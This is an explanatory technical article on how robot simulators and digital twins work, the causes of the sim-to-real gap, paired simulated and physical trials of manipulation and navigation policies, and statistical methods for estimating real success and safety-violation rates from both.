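# Simulation, digital twins and the sim-to-real gap in validating robot behavior

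## How robot simulators work and where they depart from reality

A robot simulator is software that computes how a robot, its sensors and its surroundings would respond to the robot's actions. Control engineers have used simplified models of their machines for decades, but many robots now run a learned policy, a program (usually a trained neural network) that turns observations into actions. Nobody can tell from the network's weights what it will do when a part slips or someone reaches into the workspace. Developers have to test it, and they do much of this in simulation before the robot touches real objects or works near people. How much a simulated trial (one complete attempt at a task) can show about the physical robot depends on what the simulator leaves out and what claim the result is meant to support.

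Engineers test robots in simulation partly because physical testing is expensive. Physical tests can't run faster than real time, they wear down the robot, and someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. They can also be dangerous. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's description of its own simulation framework, lists high-speed collisions, hardware malfunctions and movement among unpredictable people as events that are hard to reproduce physically and that put people and equipment at risk. Simulating these events avoids damage and injury. Unlike a physical trial, a simulated one can also restart from an exactly saved state, as *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out. An engineer can therefore repeat the same grasp with a different friction coefficient and see what changes.

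Simulators can also generate robot experience much faster than real time. NVIDIA reached more than 1.6 million simulation steps per second while training an arm to open a cabinet drawer, by running thousands of copies of the scene in parallel on eight graphics processors. If each step stood for a sixtieth of a second, that would be over seven hours of robot time every second. That policy didn't use cameras. Simulation is far slower for policies that do, because drawing images is usually the slowest part of the computation.

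### One step through the loop

For example, a policy controlling an arm that has to open a drawer might receive a camera image and the current joint angles as its observation and output a new target angle for each joint as its action. The framework clips the action to the permitted range and passes it through a motor model, which turns target angles into torques. *Isaac Lab* offers several such models, including one that holds commands back for a set number of steps to imitate communication delay.

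The physics engine, the part of the simulator that computes motion, contact and friction, then advances the scene, often in several short substeps for each action of the policy. In each substep it works out where every body is and which bodies touch, and then solves for the forces and accelerations. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the manual of a widely used engine, gives the equation of motion, which with *a* for acceleration reads

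M·a + c = τ + Jᵀf

Here M is the inertia of the robot and objects, c combines gravity and the forces that come from rotation, τ is the torque from the motors and other applied forces, and f is the force at the contacts, which Jᵀ converts into torques at the joints. Once the engine has computed the acceleration, it moves time forward by a small step h. In the simplest scheme, the new velocity is the old one plus h times the acceleration, and the new position is the old one plus h times the new velocity. If h is too large, the simulation becomes unstable, and if it is very small, the simulation takes longer to run with little gain in accuracy.

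The difficult term is f, because the contact forces aren't known in advance. The engine has to solve for them at every time step as well as integrate the motion, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. In the idealized model, two rigid bodies at a contact either separate or push on each other, never both. MuJoCo relaxes this condition to make the problem quick to solve, which lets bodies overlap slightly. Its developers reasonably point out that real materials also deform a little and that the rigid model is itself an approximation. The difference hardly matters for many tasks, but it can decide whether a tight insertion succeeds, since a soft contact may let a part slide into place where, according to *Physical AI*, the real part would bind.

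Simulators also approximate shapes. When MuJoCo checks for collisions, it replaces a complex mesh with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses it. A mug modeled as one mesh still looks normal on screen, but its collision shape is solid across the top, so nothing can drop into it until the user splits the mesh into several convex pieces.

After the physics engine runs, the renderer produces the image each camera would see. More realistic systems do this by tracing rays of light through the scene. The framework then checks whether the drawer counts as open or time has run out, resets the scene if either is true, and gives the policy a new observation for its next action. Some developers replace the physics engine and renderer with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot would see after each action, but the loop is the same.

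### A generic simulator and a digital twin

Most simulated robots are generic. The model uses the masses and motor limits from the data sheet and represents any arm of that type, placed in an invented scene. A digital twin models one particular physical robot or cell and is updated with data from it so that the two stay matched. Suppose a factory has two arms of the same make, one with a worn gearbox. A generic model would be the same for both. A twin of the worn arm should reproduce the play in its joints, and someone has to update the twin when a mechanic replaces the gearbox.

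*Physical AI* requires a digital twin to have a link to an identifiable counterpart and a way of keeping the two in step, however realistic the twin looks. If the twin is used for predictions, it must also capture the variables on which the decision depends. Joint speeds may be enough to predict cycle times, but not how hard the arm would hit someone. Adjusting the parameters until the output matches measurements (calibration) makes a twin more accurate for that one machine, but the result may not carry over to the machine next to it.

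### Four sources of the gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and how the physical robot behaves under the same policy. It depends on the policy as well as the simulator. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) distinguish the mismatch between the two environments from the "performance gap", |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, which is the absolute difference between a policy π's expected scores in simulation and in reality. A crude simulator can give a small performance gap if the policy tolerates the simulator's errors, but the gap can be large if the policy exploits those errors to score very well in simulation.

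*Physical AI* sorts the causes into four groups, and the sorting is useful because each calls for a different repair.

Simulated dynamics differ from real ones. Friction is the standard example. A gripper that holds a box securely in simulation may let a real one slip because the cardboard is smoother than the model assumed. Aljalbout and colleagues write that most simulators treat a motor as delivering torque instantly and in proportion to the command, whereas a real motor lags, has play in its gears and ignores very small commands. A mobile robot's battery voltage also drops under load, which reduces the available torque just when the robot accelerates hardest. In *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a lecture at Stanford, Shi distinguishes wrong parameters from effects that the simulator leaves out. Measurements can correct a wrong friction coefficient, but adjusting it won't make up for a cable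 that is missing from the model and that twists and pulls on the real robot's wrist.

**Observation.** Simulated sensor readings can differ from real ones even when the physics is right. A policy trained in evenly lit scenes can lose track of a part when sunlight falls across the bench. Depth cameras, which measure the distance to each point in view, often return nothing for shiny or transparent surfaces, so a steel drawer handle that is complete in simulation may appear as a hole in the real image. Simulators commonly add random noise to imitate imperfect sensors, but Aljalbout and colleagues note that real noise varies with distance, motion and surface, and that its errors cluster at the edges of objects. A typical symptom is that the robot makes a sensible movement in slightly the wrong place or slightly too late.

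**Distribution.** A policy can fail even when the simulator models the physics and sensors accurately for every test scene, because the real robot meets objects and situations that nobody simulated. For example, the test set might have twenty upright mugs, while the real kitchen has one lying on its side under a cloth. Domain randomization, which varies the simulator's settings at random, widens the range of conditions, but only along the dimensions its designer chose. A less obvious difference is in how trials start. A simulator can place an object at an exact position and velocity, but a person resetting a real table cannot, so even trials of the "same" task begin from different states.

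A simulator's success criteria may count an attempt as successful when it would fail in reality. For example, a rule that counts a plug as inserted once it reaches the right depth will also count one that would fall out of a real socket. Rules can also rely on information that exists only in software, such as an exact record of every collision. The physical test then needs a different rule, so the two success rates no longer measure the same thing.

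Engineers cannot distinguish these causes using only a success or failure flag. In a hypothetical case from *Physical AI*, mobile robots at one office approach and grip a kitchen drawer correctly but stall when they pull. Engineers rebuild the scene in simulation, where the robot makes the same approach and the drawer opens easily. Because only the pull differs, they suspect the simulated drawer. They pull the real drawer with a force-sensing gripper and find a soft-close damper and a catch that the model lacked. More varied lighting or a better camera model would not have fixed this failure.

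### How small errors grow

None of these errors has to be large to matter, because each action starts from wherever the last one left the robot. Suppose that at every step the real gripper ends up 0.1 mm away from where the simulator puts it, even from the same starting point and with the same command. Let e be the difference that has built up so far, and let a be the factor by which one step shrinks or stretches it. Then

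e(next) = a × e + 0.1 mm

With a = 1, the differences add up to 5 mm after 50 steps. With a = 0.9, the policy and the physics together remove a tenth of the accumulated difference at each step, so it never exceeds 1 mm. A policy that watches the handle and corrects its aim behaves this way. With a = 1.1, the difference reaches about 116 mm after 50 steps, and the gripper misses the drawer. The same kind of growth occurs with a tray whose tilt makes it tip further. The simulator is equally accurate per step in all three cases.

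Policies that learn by imitating demonstrations have a further weakness, because they have seen only the states that the demonstrator visited. A small mistake takes the policy somewhere unfamiliar, where its next action is likely to be worse. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls this process by its usual name, compounding errors. Ross and Bagnell put a bound on it in 2010, which *Physical AI* restates. If the policy errs with probability ε on the demonstrator's states, and each step carries a penalty of at most 1, the expected extra penalty over T steps can be of order T²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple it. For continuous actions such as joint motions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some settings that look harmless, the penalty grows exponentially with the number of steps, relative to the error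 on the demonstrations. These are worst cases. How badly errors compound on a given robot depends largely on the stability of the system, which the factor a represents above, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyzes the problem in those terms.

According to MuJoCo's manual, when bodies touch, any numerical difference between two states, however small, becomes significant over time, as it does in real physics. The same starting state and commands can also produce different motions in two versions of the engine. A simulated trial therefore cannot be expected to match its physical counterpart movement for movement over a long task, but the results may still agree over many trials. How much agreement is enough depends on the claim being made.

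### Ranking, success rate and rate of harm

The least demanding claim to test in simulation is that policy A is better than policy B. A simulator can be badly wrong and still support this claim, provided its errors affect both policies about equally. If the simulated drawer has no damper, both policies will open it too often, and the better one may well stay ahead. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) compared two policies on tasks with a cup, a roll of tape and a pen. The policy that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot in eight of nine combinations of scene and task, even though the simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. The exception, a cup task, suggests that a large lead in simulation doesn't guarantee any lead in reality. The two policies succeeded 40% and 35% of the time on the real robot, a difference small enough to be chance, but 37.5% and 73.75%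 of the time in simulation.

To claim that a policy succeeds at a given rate, say 90% of the time, one has to know how large the simulator's error is, not just that it is shared, and measuring it takes physical trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) treats simulation as a valuable proxy but keeps real-world evaluation as the gold standard, because the mix of environments a robot will meet is difficult to reproduce in a simulator.

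The most demanding claim is that the policy harms someone less often than a given rate. A success rate cannot establish this, because a robot can finish its task and hurt someone along the way. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, warn against reading task success as direct evidence of safety and add that good benchmark results do not establish coverage of rare cases. Harm also tends to depend on contact forces and human behavior, both of which simulators model poorly.

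*MANIGUARD* (2026) found that simulation tracked real success rates closely but not real safety violations. It tested three policies under four conditions in matched simulated and physical scenes, with 30 simulated and 30 real trials for each of the twelve combinations. Simulation put the policies in the same overall order as reality in all four conditions. The correlation r, which measures on a scale from -1 to 1 how closely simulated and real scores rise and fall together (not whether they are equal), was 0.91 for success rates. For the violation rate, the share of trials in which the robot broke a stated safety requirement, it was 0.09, practically no relation. Simulation put one policy strictly ahead of another on violations in six cases, and the real trials matched that order in only two. With only twelve data points, neither correlation is precise. The kind of misbehavior did carry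 over, however. One policy, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, knocked an object over before opening the drawer both in simulation and on the real arm. In this experiment, simulation seems more useful for discovering what a robot may do wrong than for estimating how often it will do so.

Knocking over an object is also much less serious than injuring a person, and injuries should be much rarer. To show with 95% confidence that harm occurs in fewer than one trial in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials with no harm. A simulator can run that many in an afternoon, but the bound then applies to the simulated robot. Applying it to the physical robot requires evidence that the simulator reproduces the rare, harmful trials accurately.

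## Paired trials of the same policy in simulation and on a real robot

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same policy in it and on the physical robot. Engineers copy a real scene into the simulator, start the simulated and real robots from matching positions, run several policies and compare the scores. This saves no robot time at first, since every simulated trial needs a physical counterpart. It saves robot time later if the scores also agree for new policies, because engineers can then test those in simulation alone.

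### SIMPLER and its two scores

An influential early example for robot arms is SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common laboratory setups. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu et al., 2024) compared the simulated and real performance of policies trained on data from real robots, including RT-1-X and the open-source Octo, over about 1,500 trials.

They needed the simulator only to rank policies in the same order as the real robot, so they didn't try to build an exact replica, which would have meant measuring the mass and friction of every object. They replayed commands from recorded demonstrations in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm until its gripper followed nearly the same path as the real one. For the camera images, they put photographs of the real background behind the simulated robot and copied object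 textures from photographs.

Li and colleagues judge this with two scores. One is the correlation r, which earlier work on navigation in the Habitat simulator had also used. The other is their own, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation for that pair is the difference between their real success rates. If the order is right, the violation is zero. For N policies,

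MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

Each policy contributes its worst mix-up, and a perfect ranking scores 0.

Suppose policies A, B and C succeed in 20%, 40% and 70% of real trials and in 50%, 65% and 90% of simulated ones. The simulated rates rank the policies correctly, so the MMRV is 0, and they rise almost linearly with the real rates, so r is above 0.99. But every simulated rate is 20 to 30 points too high. A customer who required a 60% success rate and relied on the simulation would accept B, which succeeds in only 40% of real trials.

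If the simulator gave B 95% instead of 65%, it would rank B above C, although C is 30 points better on the robot. B and C would each contribute 0.30 and A nothing, so the MMRV would be 0.20, and r would fall to 0.74. If C were only 2 points better than B on the robot, the same mistake would give an MMRV of about 0.01. An ordinary rank correlation would be the same in both cases, even though a 2-point difference between real success rates is often noise.

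The value of r also depends on how much the tested policies differ in success rate. If all of them succeed about half the time, a few lucky trials can change r drastically. If the set also includes one very bad policy and one very good one, even a crude simulator can produce a high r.

### Rankings of policies and of tasks

In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) extended paired trials to objects that bend. A pasted background doesn't work well for a camera mounted on the robot's wrist, so they scanned the workspace with a phone and rebuilt it by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small colored blobs that software can draw from any angle. They modeled a plush sloth and a cotton rope as many small masses joined by springs, and set the springs' stiffness from a video of a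 person handling each object. The tasks were to pack the toy into a box, thread the rope through a clip and push a rigid T-shaped block to a target position. To match the starting positions, operators overlaid the simulated scene on the live camera picture and moved the real objects until they lined up with the simulated ones.

Simulated success rates followed the real ones closely. On the rope and block tasks, they did so much more closely than rates from a comparison simulator made with Isaac Lab. But Zhang and colleagues counted versions of each policy saved at different stages of training as separate data points. Poor early versions widen the spread of success rates, which by itself tends to raise the correlation, r. Still, choosing which saved version to put on the robot is a realistic use for such a simulator.

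Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, tested five finished policies under unusually tight controls. Hickok built a digital twin of a real SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150, and the room around it. Four of the policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motion. The fifth is an agent in which a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, writes code to move the arm and calls one of the other four, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp objects. None of the five had been given real data from this setup. Each attempted the same 45 layouts in the twin and on the physical arm, with instructions such as placing the tongs between a razor and a toy fire truck.

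| Policy | Simulated successes | Real successes | Pairs with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 76% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 64% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 56% |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 64% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 91% |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, so the MMRV is 0. The value of r is 0.90. The perfect ranking is partly luck, since only one real success separates the bottom two policies. The 95% confidence interval for the MMRV reaches 0.169.

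Simulation overestimated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Of the 67 trial pairs with different outcomes, 57 succeeded only in simulation. A plastic bin caused many of the real failures. It was much lighter than its simulated copy, an error that weighing it would have caught. The arm therefore pushed the real bin aside more easily, and a trial failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. GR00T put a single object into the bin in nine of nine simulated trials but only three of nine real ones.

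The agreement on individual trials is weaker than the percentages suggest. MolmoAct2 has the highest percentage mainly because it failed so often, including both times in 34 of its 41 matching pairs. GR00T's results matched in 56% of pairs, but about 47% would match by chance, given its success rates. It succeeded on 25 layouts in simulation but on only 8 of those with the real arm. A simulator can therefore rank policies well but poorly predict what a given policy will do in a particular scene.

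Measuring a simulator's error requires testing the same policy in simulation and on the robot. In a separate comparison, Hickok trained one version of GR00T on real data and tested it on the robot, and trained another on simulated data and tested it in the twin. The version trained on simulated data succeeded in 45% of 906 matched episodes, against 61% for the version trained on real data. Trials with identical policies show that the twin overestimates success, but this comparison alone would suggest the reverse.

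Hickok's suggestion to read simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones may be sensible for this twin, but it isn't a general rule, because simulation underestimated real success in X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026). The company copied eight physical tasks into simulation and ran one policy, trained only on real data, in both versions. Its r therefore measures whether the same tasks are hard in both. For success rates, r was 0.96 across five general tasks, such as putting fruit in a basket, but fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. The 0.84 that the company advertises also covers all eight tasks, but is for a score that gives credit for partial progress. Because the company tested only one policy, none of these figures can show that the simulator would rank two policies correctly.

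The results differed most on a task in which two arms place a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf. The policy succeeded in 70% of real trials and in no simulated ones. In simulation, the first attempt to place the glasses tended to fail, and the legs of the glasses could fold, which left the policy in a situation unlike anything in its training data. X Square Robot had already tuned the simulated arms to follow recorded real movements to within millimeters, but it notes in its report that settings that reproduce a movement well may still not be best for tasks with a lot of contact.

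In another task, the robot had to put a spoon in a bowl. The success rates were fairly close, at 100% in reality and 80% in simulation, but the behavior was very different. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one needed about ten tries in nearly every trial. The success rate doesn't reflect those extra attempts, though each one is another chance to knock something over.

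### Success matched, violations did not

Simulation tracked the success rates in *MANIGUARD* (r = 0.91) but not the violation rates (0.09), and the counts behind those correlations make the problem more concrete. In the clutter task, the arm had to take an item out of crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the cabinet task, it had to open a drawer without toppling or dropping the objects around it. Each of the three policies made 30 attempts in the original scene and 30 in a changed one, where the target had a new appearance or the objects stood elsewhere. Added up over the three policies, the results are:

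| Task and scene (90 trials each) | Simulated successes | Real successes | Simulated violations | Real violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, original | 57 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| Clutter, changed | 41 | 49 | 0 | 53 |
| Cabinet, original | 23 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| Cabinet, changed | 10 | 10 | 19 | 37 |

Over all 360 trials, the policies succeeded about as often in simulation (131 times) as on the robot (134 times), but they broke a safety requirement more often on the robot (123 times) than in simulation (46 times).

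The clutter task is the most worrying. In the changed scenes, π0.5 succeeded in 27 of 30 real trials, compared with 18 of 30 in simulation. But 17 of those 30 real trials included a violation, and none of the simulated ones did. More simulated trials would probably not have revealed the problem. In the full benchmark, four policies ran 3,300 simulated clutter trials without a violation. If those trials were independent, the simulated violation rate would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. On the robot, three of the four policies had violations in 57 of 180 trials, nearly a third, though in only one physical scene.

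In the cabinet task, simulation and the real robot agree more closely on the total number of violations, but not on the number for each policy. In the original scene, π0.5, π0 and GR00T had 6, 9 and 12 violations in simulation and 4, 4 and 21 on the robot. Across the task's six combinations of policy and scene, the correlation between simulated and real violations is r = 0.02, so the zeros from the clutter task are not the reason for the low overall correlation.

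*MANIGUARD* also reports an r of 0.88 for "safe success", the share of trials in which the robot finishes the task without a violation. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because safe success was almost the same as success in simulation, where only 4 of 131 successes were unsafe. On the robot, 32 of 134 successes were unsafe.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the experiment matched and scored the trials. The physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a glass that stands slightly closer to the target is easier to knock over. In simulation, software checked every step against exact object positions. On the robot, an operator scored the trials and might count a wobble that the software would ignore. *MANIGUARD* therefore presents the comparison as an initial study. Having the operator score videos of the simulated trials by the same standard would show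 how much the scoring matters. Scoring probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement, though, because the operator counted only 4 violations in the original clutter scene and 53 in the changed ones.

A more likely explanation, in part, is that a policy that misses a grasp can look again and retry, so a small error in the simulated contact often doesn't change whether it succeeds. But toppling a glass makes the trial unsafe whatever the robot does next. Violation rates should therefore depend more than success rates on exactly how each contact goes, which is what simulators model worst.

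Violation rates also depend on how much the robot does. A policy that never touches anything has a violation rate of zero. *MANIGUARD* therefore splits the rate into the probability that the robot touches a relevant object and the probability that it commits a violation once it has. In simulation, π0.5 without training on these tasks touched a relevant object in 41% of trials and committed a violation in 54% of those, for an overall rate of 22%. After training, the figures were 84% and 21%, for an overall rate of 17.5%. The overall rate fell only a little because the robot touched relevant objects about twice as often, even though it was much less likely to commit a violation when it did.

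Something similar may have happened on the real cabinet task, where GR00T's violations dropped from 21 in the original scene to 4 in the changed one. GR00T hardly became more capable, since 25 of the 30 trials in the changed scene ended with neither a success nor a violation. A simulator has to reproduce both how active the robot is and how risky each contact is, and errors in the two can cancel out or add up.

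### A navigation robot whose safety rate held

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to report the opposite result. They trained a policy to drive a small wheeled robot through a simulated 10-by-10-meter arena with eight cylindrical obstacles, then ran it 500 times on a physical Clearpath Jackal in a laboratory with a matching layout. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% on the robot, but the "safety rate" barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%.

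This safety rate is the share of states recorded during the trials that pass a calculated check, not the share of trials without an accident. For each state, He and colleagues compute the range of speeds and turns that the policy could command if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They take nine commands from that range and calculate whether any would bring the robot within 0.4 meters of an obstacle before its next decision. If none would, the state counts as safe.

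A robot can pass this check almost all the time and still crash. In the real trials that ended in a collision, 91% of states passed. Collisions ended 8% of the real trials, so the unsafe states in those trials make up only about 0.7% of all states, assuming trials of similar length, and barely affect the average. The share of trials with a collision rose almost fivefold, from 1.7% in simulation to 8.0% on the robot.

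The check is also partly a simulation. It starts from a state recorded on the real robot, but then calculates where the robot would go using a simple motion model in which the robot moves exactly as commanded. He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to sensor noise and actuation delays, among other difficulties of physical deployment. The motion model leaves out these delays, so the calculated safety rate can stay the same even when delays cause the real Jackal to hit more cylinders.

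The navigation study's collision rate is comparable to *MANIGUARD*'s violation rate, and both were higher on the robot than in simulation. The collision rate rose by about 6 percentage points, compared with 21 for the violation rate. One reason may be that the navigation task was easier to simulate. The obstacles don't move and the robot only has to avoid them, so the simulator needs accurate geometry and motion but not accurate contact forces.

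Success and safety are also nearly the same measure in this task, because a collision ends the trial. The success and collision rates add up to 100% in simulation and 98% on the robot, so a simulator that predicts success will also predict collisions. In the clutter task, by contrast, a robot can deliver the right cup and still knock over a glass.

The simulated robot was a TurtleBot3, a different and smaller machine than the Jackal, so some of the extra collisions may come from the change of robot. He and colleagues also give paired results for only one policy, so the results cannot show whether simulation would correctly rank several policies by collision rate.

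### World models as test environments

Copying scenes into a physics engine takes a lot of work and is easy to get wrong, as with the light plastic bin. A world model avoids much of this by generating the camera images directly. It can start from a photograph of the real scene, and a person or another AI model then watches the resulting video and decides whether the robot succeeded. The Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind, for example, evaluated its policies inside Veo, Google's video generator.

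Users don't have to enter a mass or a friction coefficient, because the model has learned from video what usually happens when a gripper closes on a cup. But the model also doesn't provide exact object positions or contact forces to check. If a glass topples outside the frame, or the model doesn't draw it toppling, the test shows no violation.

World models such as ProWorld and HF-WM have reached high correlations in tests of this kind. DreamTrue was tested against a simulator rather than a robot, so any agreement is only indirect evidence about physical behavior.

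A world model's results can also correlate highly with real ones even when the model has a serious fault. World models tend to show failed actions succeeding. For example, the gripper closes beside the cup, but the cup still rises with it in the next frames. Hickok cites 2026 work by Xu and colleagues reporting that released models often predict success for trials known to have failed. A plausible reason is that most training videos show demonstrations in which the grasp works.

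A short calculation shows why r can miss this. Let s be a policy's real success rate and h the share of its failures that the model turns into successes. The predicted success rate is then

s + h × (1 − s)

If the model turns half of all failures into successes (h = 0.5), policies with real success rates of 20%, 40% and 70% get predicted rates of 60%, 70% and 85%. With enough trials, r is still exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0. The correlation looks perfect as long as h is about the same for every policy, because the predicted rates then lie on a straight line when plotted against the real ones. The ranking is harder to establish only because the differences between policies shrink by half, so it takes roughly four times as many trials to tell two policies apart.

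It is more informative to feed the model the recorded actions from failed real trials and count how often the generated video also ends in failure. For safety, this count matters more than the correlation. A robot often knocks something over when it misses a grasp, and a video that shows the cup rising smoothly leaves out that accident as well as the failure. Methods that steer a world model toward failures have the same problem, since they can find only failures the model can generate.

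### How far a ranking carries over

Good agreement in one laboratory may not hold in another. Wang and colleagues retested SIMPLER in a 2026 study with five policies, three simulators and 1,115 real trials, and Hickok reports that SIMPLER's ranking of the policies agreed only weakly with the real robot's. Agreement also depends heavily on the quality of the copied scene. Hickok describes another 2026 study, in which Verma and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.90 with carefully authored objects and scenes but only 0.51 with a default reconstruction.

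The choice of policies may matter as much as the scene. X Square Robot tested a policy trained on real data, which did worse in simulation than on the robot. The policies Hickok tested were fine-tuned on simulated data and did worse on the robot. Two studies are limited evidence, but a policy would plausibly do best in the kind of environment where it learned. A policy trained in a simulator can also learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as the Habitat navigation study found. A simulator that correctly ranks policies trained on real data may therefore get the ranking wrong when a simulator-trained policy is included.

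Simulated and real trials can also share conditions that hide a problem. In Hickok's trials, the simulator paused while the language model was computing, and the real arm held still. The agent took a median of 197 seconds per real trial, against 38 seconds for Galaxea 0.5 alone, but the time limit didn't count the waiting. The agent ranked first on a table where nothing moved while it computed, and it might not rank first if a person were reaching across the table.

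Within such limits, a developer with twenty similar versions of a policy can use a validated ranking to discard the weak ones in simulation and test only the best few on the robot. Estimating the real success rate from simulated scores, with a confidence interval, requires physical trials and further statistical analysis. Experiments of this size can show that a simulator misses common accidents, but they include far too few physical trials to confirm that it reproduces rare ones.

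## Estimating real failure rates from simulated and physical trials together

Physical trials alone can bound a failure rate, but the number needed grows quickly as the rate falls. If a policy fails with probability p in each trial, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is about 3/n for small p. Fifty trials without a failure therefore bound the failure rate at about 6%. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or 1,000 hours on the robot at two minutes per trial. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

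More general formulas give weaker bounds. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) applies Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any score between 0 and 1, to a run of trials without a failure. After 30,000 such trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 0.7%, which is about seventy times higher than 3/n.

Common failures are easier to estimate, but the estimates are still very uncertain with the number of trials most laboratories can run. A policy that succeeds in 40 of 50 trials has an estimated success rate of 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points. Thousands of simulated trials could narrow that range if the tester can remove the simulation's bias.

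### Removing the simulator's bias

Prediction-powered inference can estimate real failure rates from simulated and physical trials together, using a small number of paired trials. Angelopoulos and colleagues published the method in 2023 for problems where predictions are much easier to obtain than true answers. In one of their examples, people label a few galaxy images as spiral or not, and a vision model labels a much larger set.

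For a robot, the tester draws test scenes at random from the conditions of interest. In n of these scenes the policy runs both on the robot and in simulation, and in N further scenes it runs only in simulation. The N simulated trials give a cheap estimate that is probably biased. The n pairs measure the bias. The two-stage formula adds the two parts:

estimate = (mean simulated score in the N further scenes) + (mean of real minus simulated score in the n pairs)

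Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 50 real trials, 90% of their simulated counterparts, and 88% of 1,000 further simulations. The estimated real success rate is 0.88 + (0.80 − 0.90) = 0.78. This is lower than the 0.80 observed on the robot because the 50 paired scenes were slightly easier in simulation than the other 1,000.

The size of the bias doesn't matter, since the correction removes it. What matters is how much the difference between real and simulated outcomes varies from scene to scene. The variance of the estimate is

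Var(real − simulated)/n + Var(simulated)/N

while physical trials alone give Var(real)/n. With N large, simulation helps only if the real-minus-simulated difference varies less than the real outcomes do.

With the same average success rates, adding simulated trials can narrow or widen the margin of error, depending on how closely they match the real ones. In the example, the robot succeeded 40 times and the simulator 45 times. If the two disagreed in only five pairs, all of them successes in simulation and failures on the robot, the margin would shrink from 11 points to about 9. If the simulated outcomes were unrelated to the real ones, about 13 pairs would disagree and the margin would grow to 14 points, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

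This can happen even with a simulator that ranks policies perfectly. By this criterion, Hickok's digital twin would have widened the interval for three of the five policies (Galaxea 0.5, GR00T and π0.5).

### What SureSim saved

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues developed SureSim, a version of prediction-powered inference for robots, and tested it on a Franka Panda arm. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single image. For the additional simulations, they used more than 2,100 objects from RoboCASA, a library of simulated household items.

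One policy was trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, then tested on doing the same with other objects. The other, π0, was fine-tuned on seven objects and tested on putting a named object into a box. Scoring for both allowed partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp.

| Policy | Correlation of paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated | Physical trials saved |
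|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.72 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π0, four start positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π0, three start positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the tomato policy, 60 paired trials alone gave a 90% confidence interval 0.187 wide on average, and adding 700 simulations narrowed it to 0.16. For π0, Badithela and colleagues added up to about 2,100 simulations. More simulation would have helped little. When they reused simulated objects to reach 50,000 trials, the interval had stopped narrowing by about trial 5,000, because the 60 pairs limit the precision of the correction.

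The "60 paired trials" of the tomato policy took 300 physical attempts, because each trial is one object scored as the average of five attempts from different positions. Each simulated counterpart is the average of 100 attempts from slightly shifted positions. Averaging reduces the random variation between attempts, which no simulator can predict.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to safety. π0 did nearly perfectly from the three easier positions, with an average score of 0.98, so there was almost no variation in real outcomes for the simulator to predict. A robot close to deployment should also score nearly perfectly. SureSim saved the most trials on the worst-performing policy, which had an average score of 0.25.

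### Giving a weak simulator less weight

Prediction-powered inference in this form subtracts the full simulated score, even when the simulator is a poor guide. The older technique of control variates multiplies the simulated score by a weight first, and a weight near zero makes a bad simulator almost harmless. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied it to robots and self-driving cars. With n pairs, k further simulations and the best weight, the variance is the physical-only variance multiplied by

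1 − (k/(k + n)) × ρ²

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores in individual trials of one policy, whereas the r in the benchmark comparisons is the correlation between average scores across policies or tasks. For GR00T on Hickok's twin, ρ is only about 0.2, although r across the five policies is 0.90. Even unlimited simulation with the best weight would reduce the variance of the estimate by only 4%.

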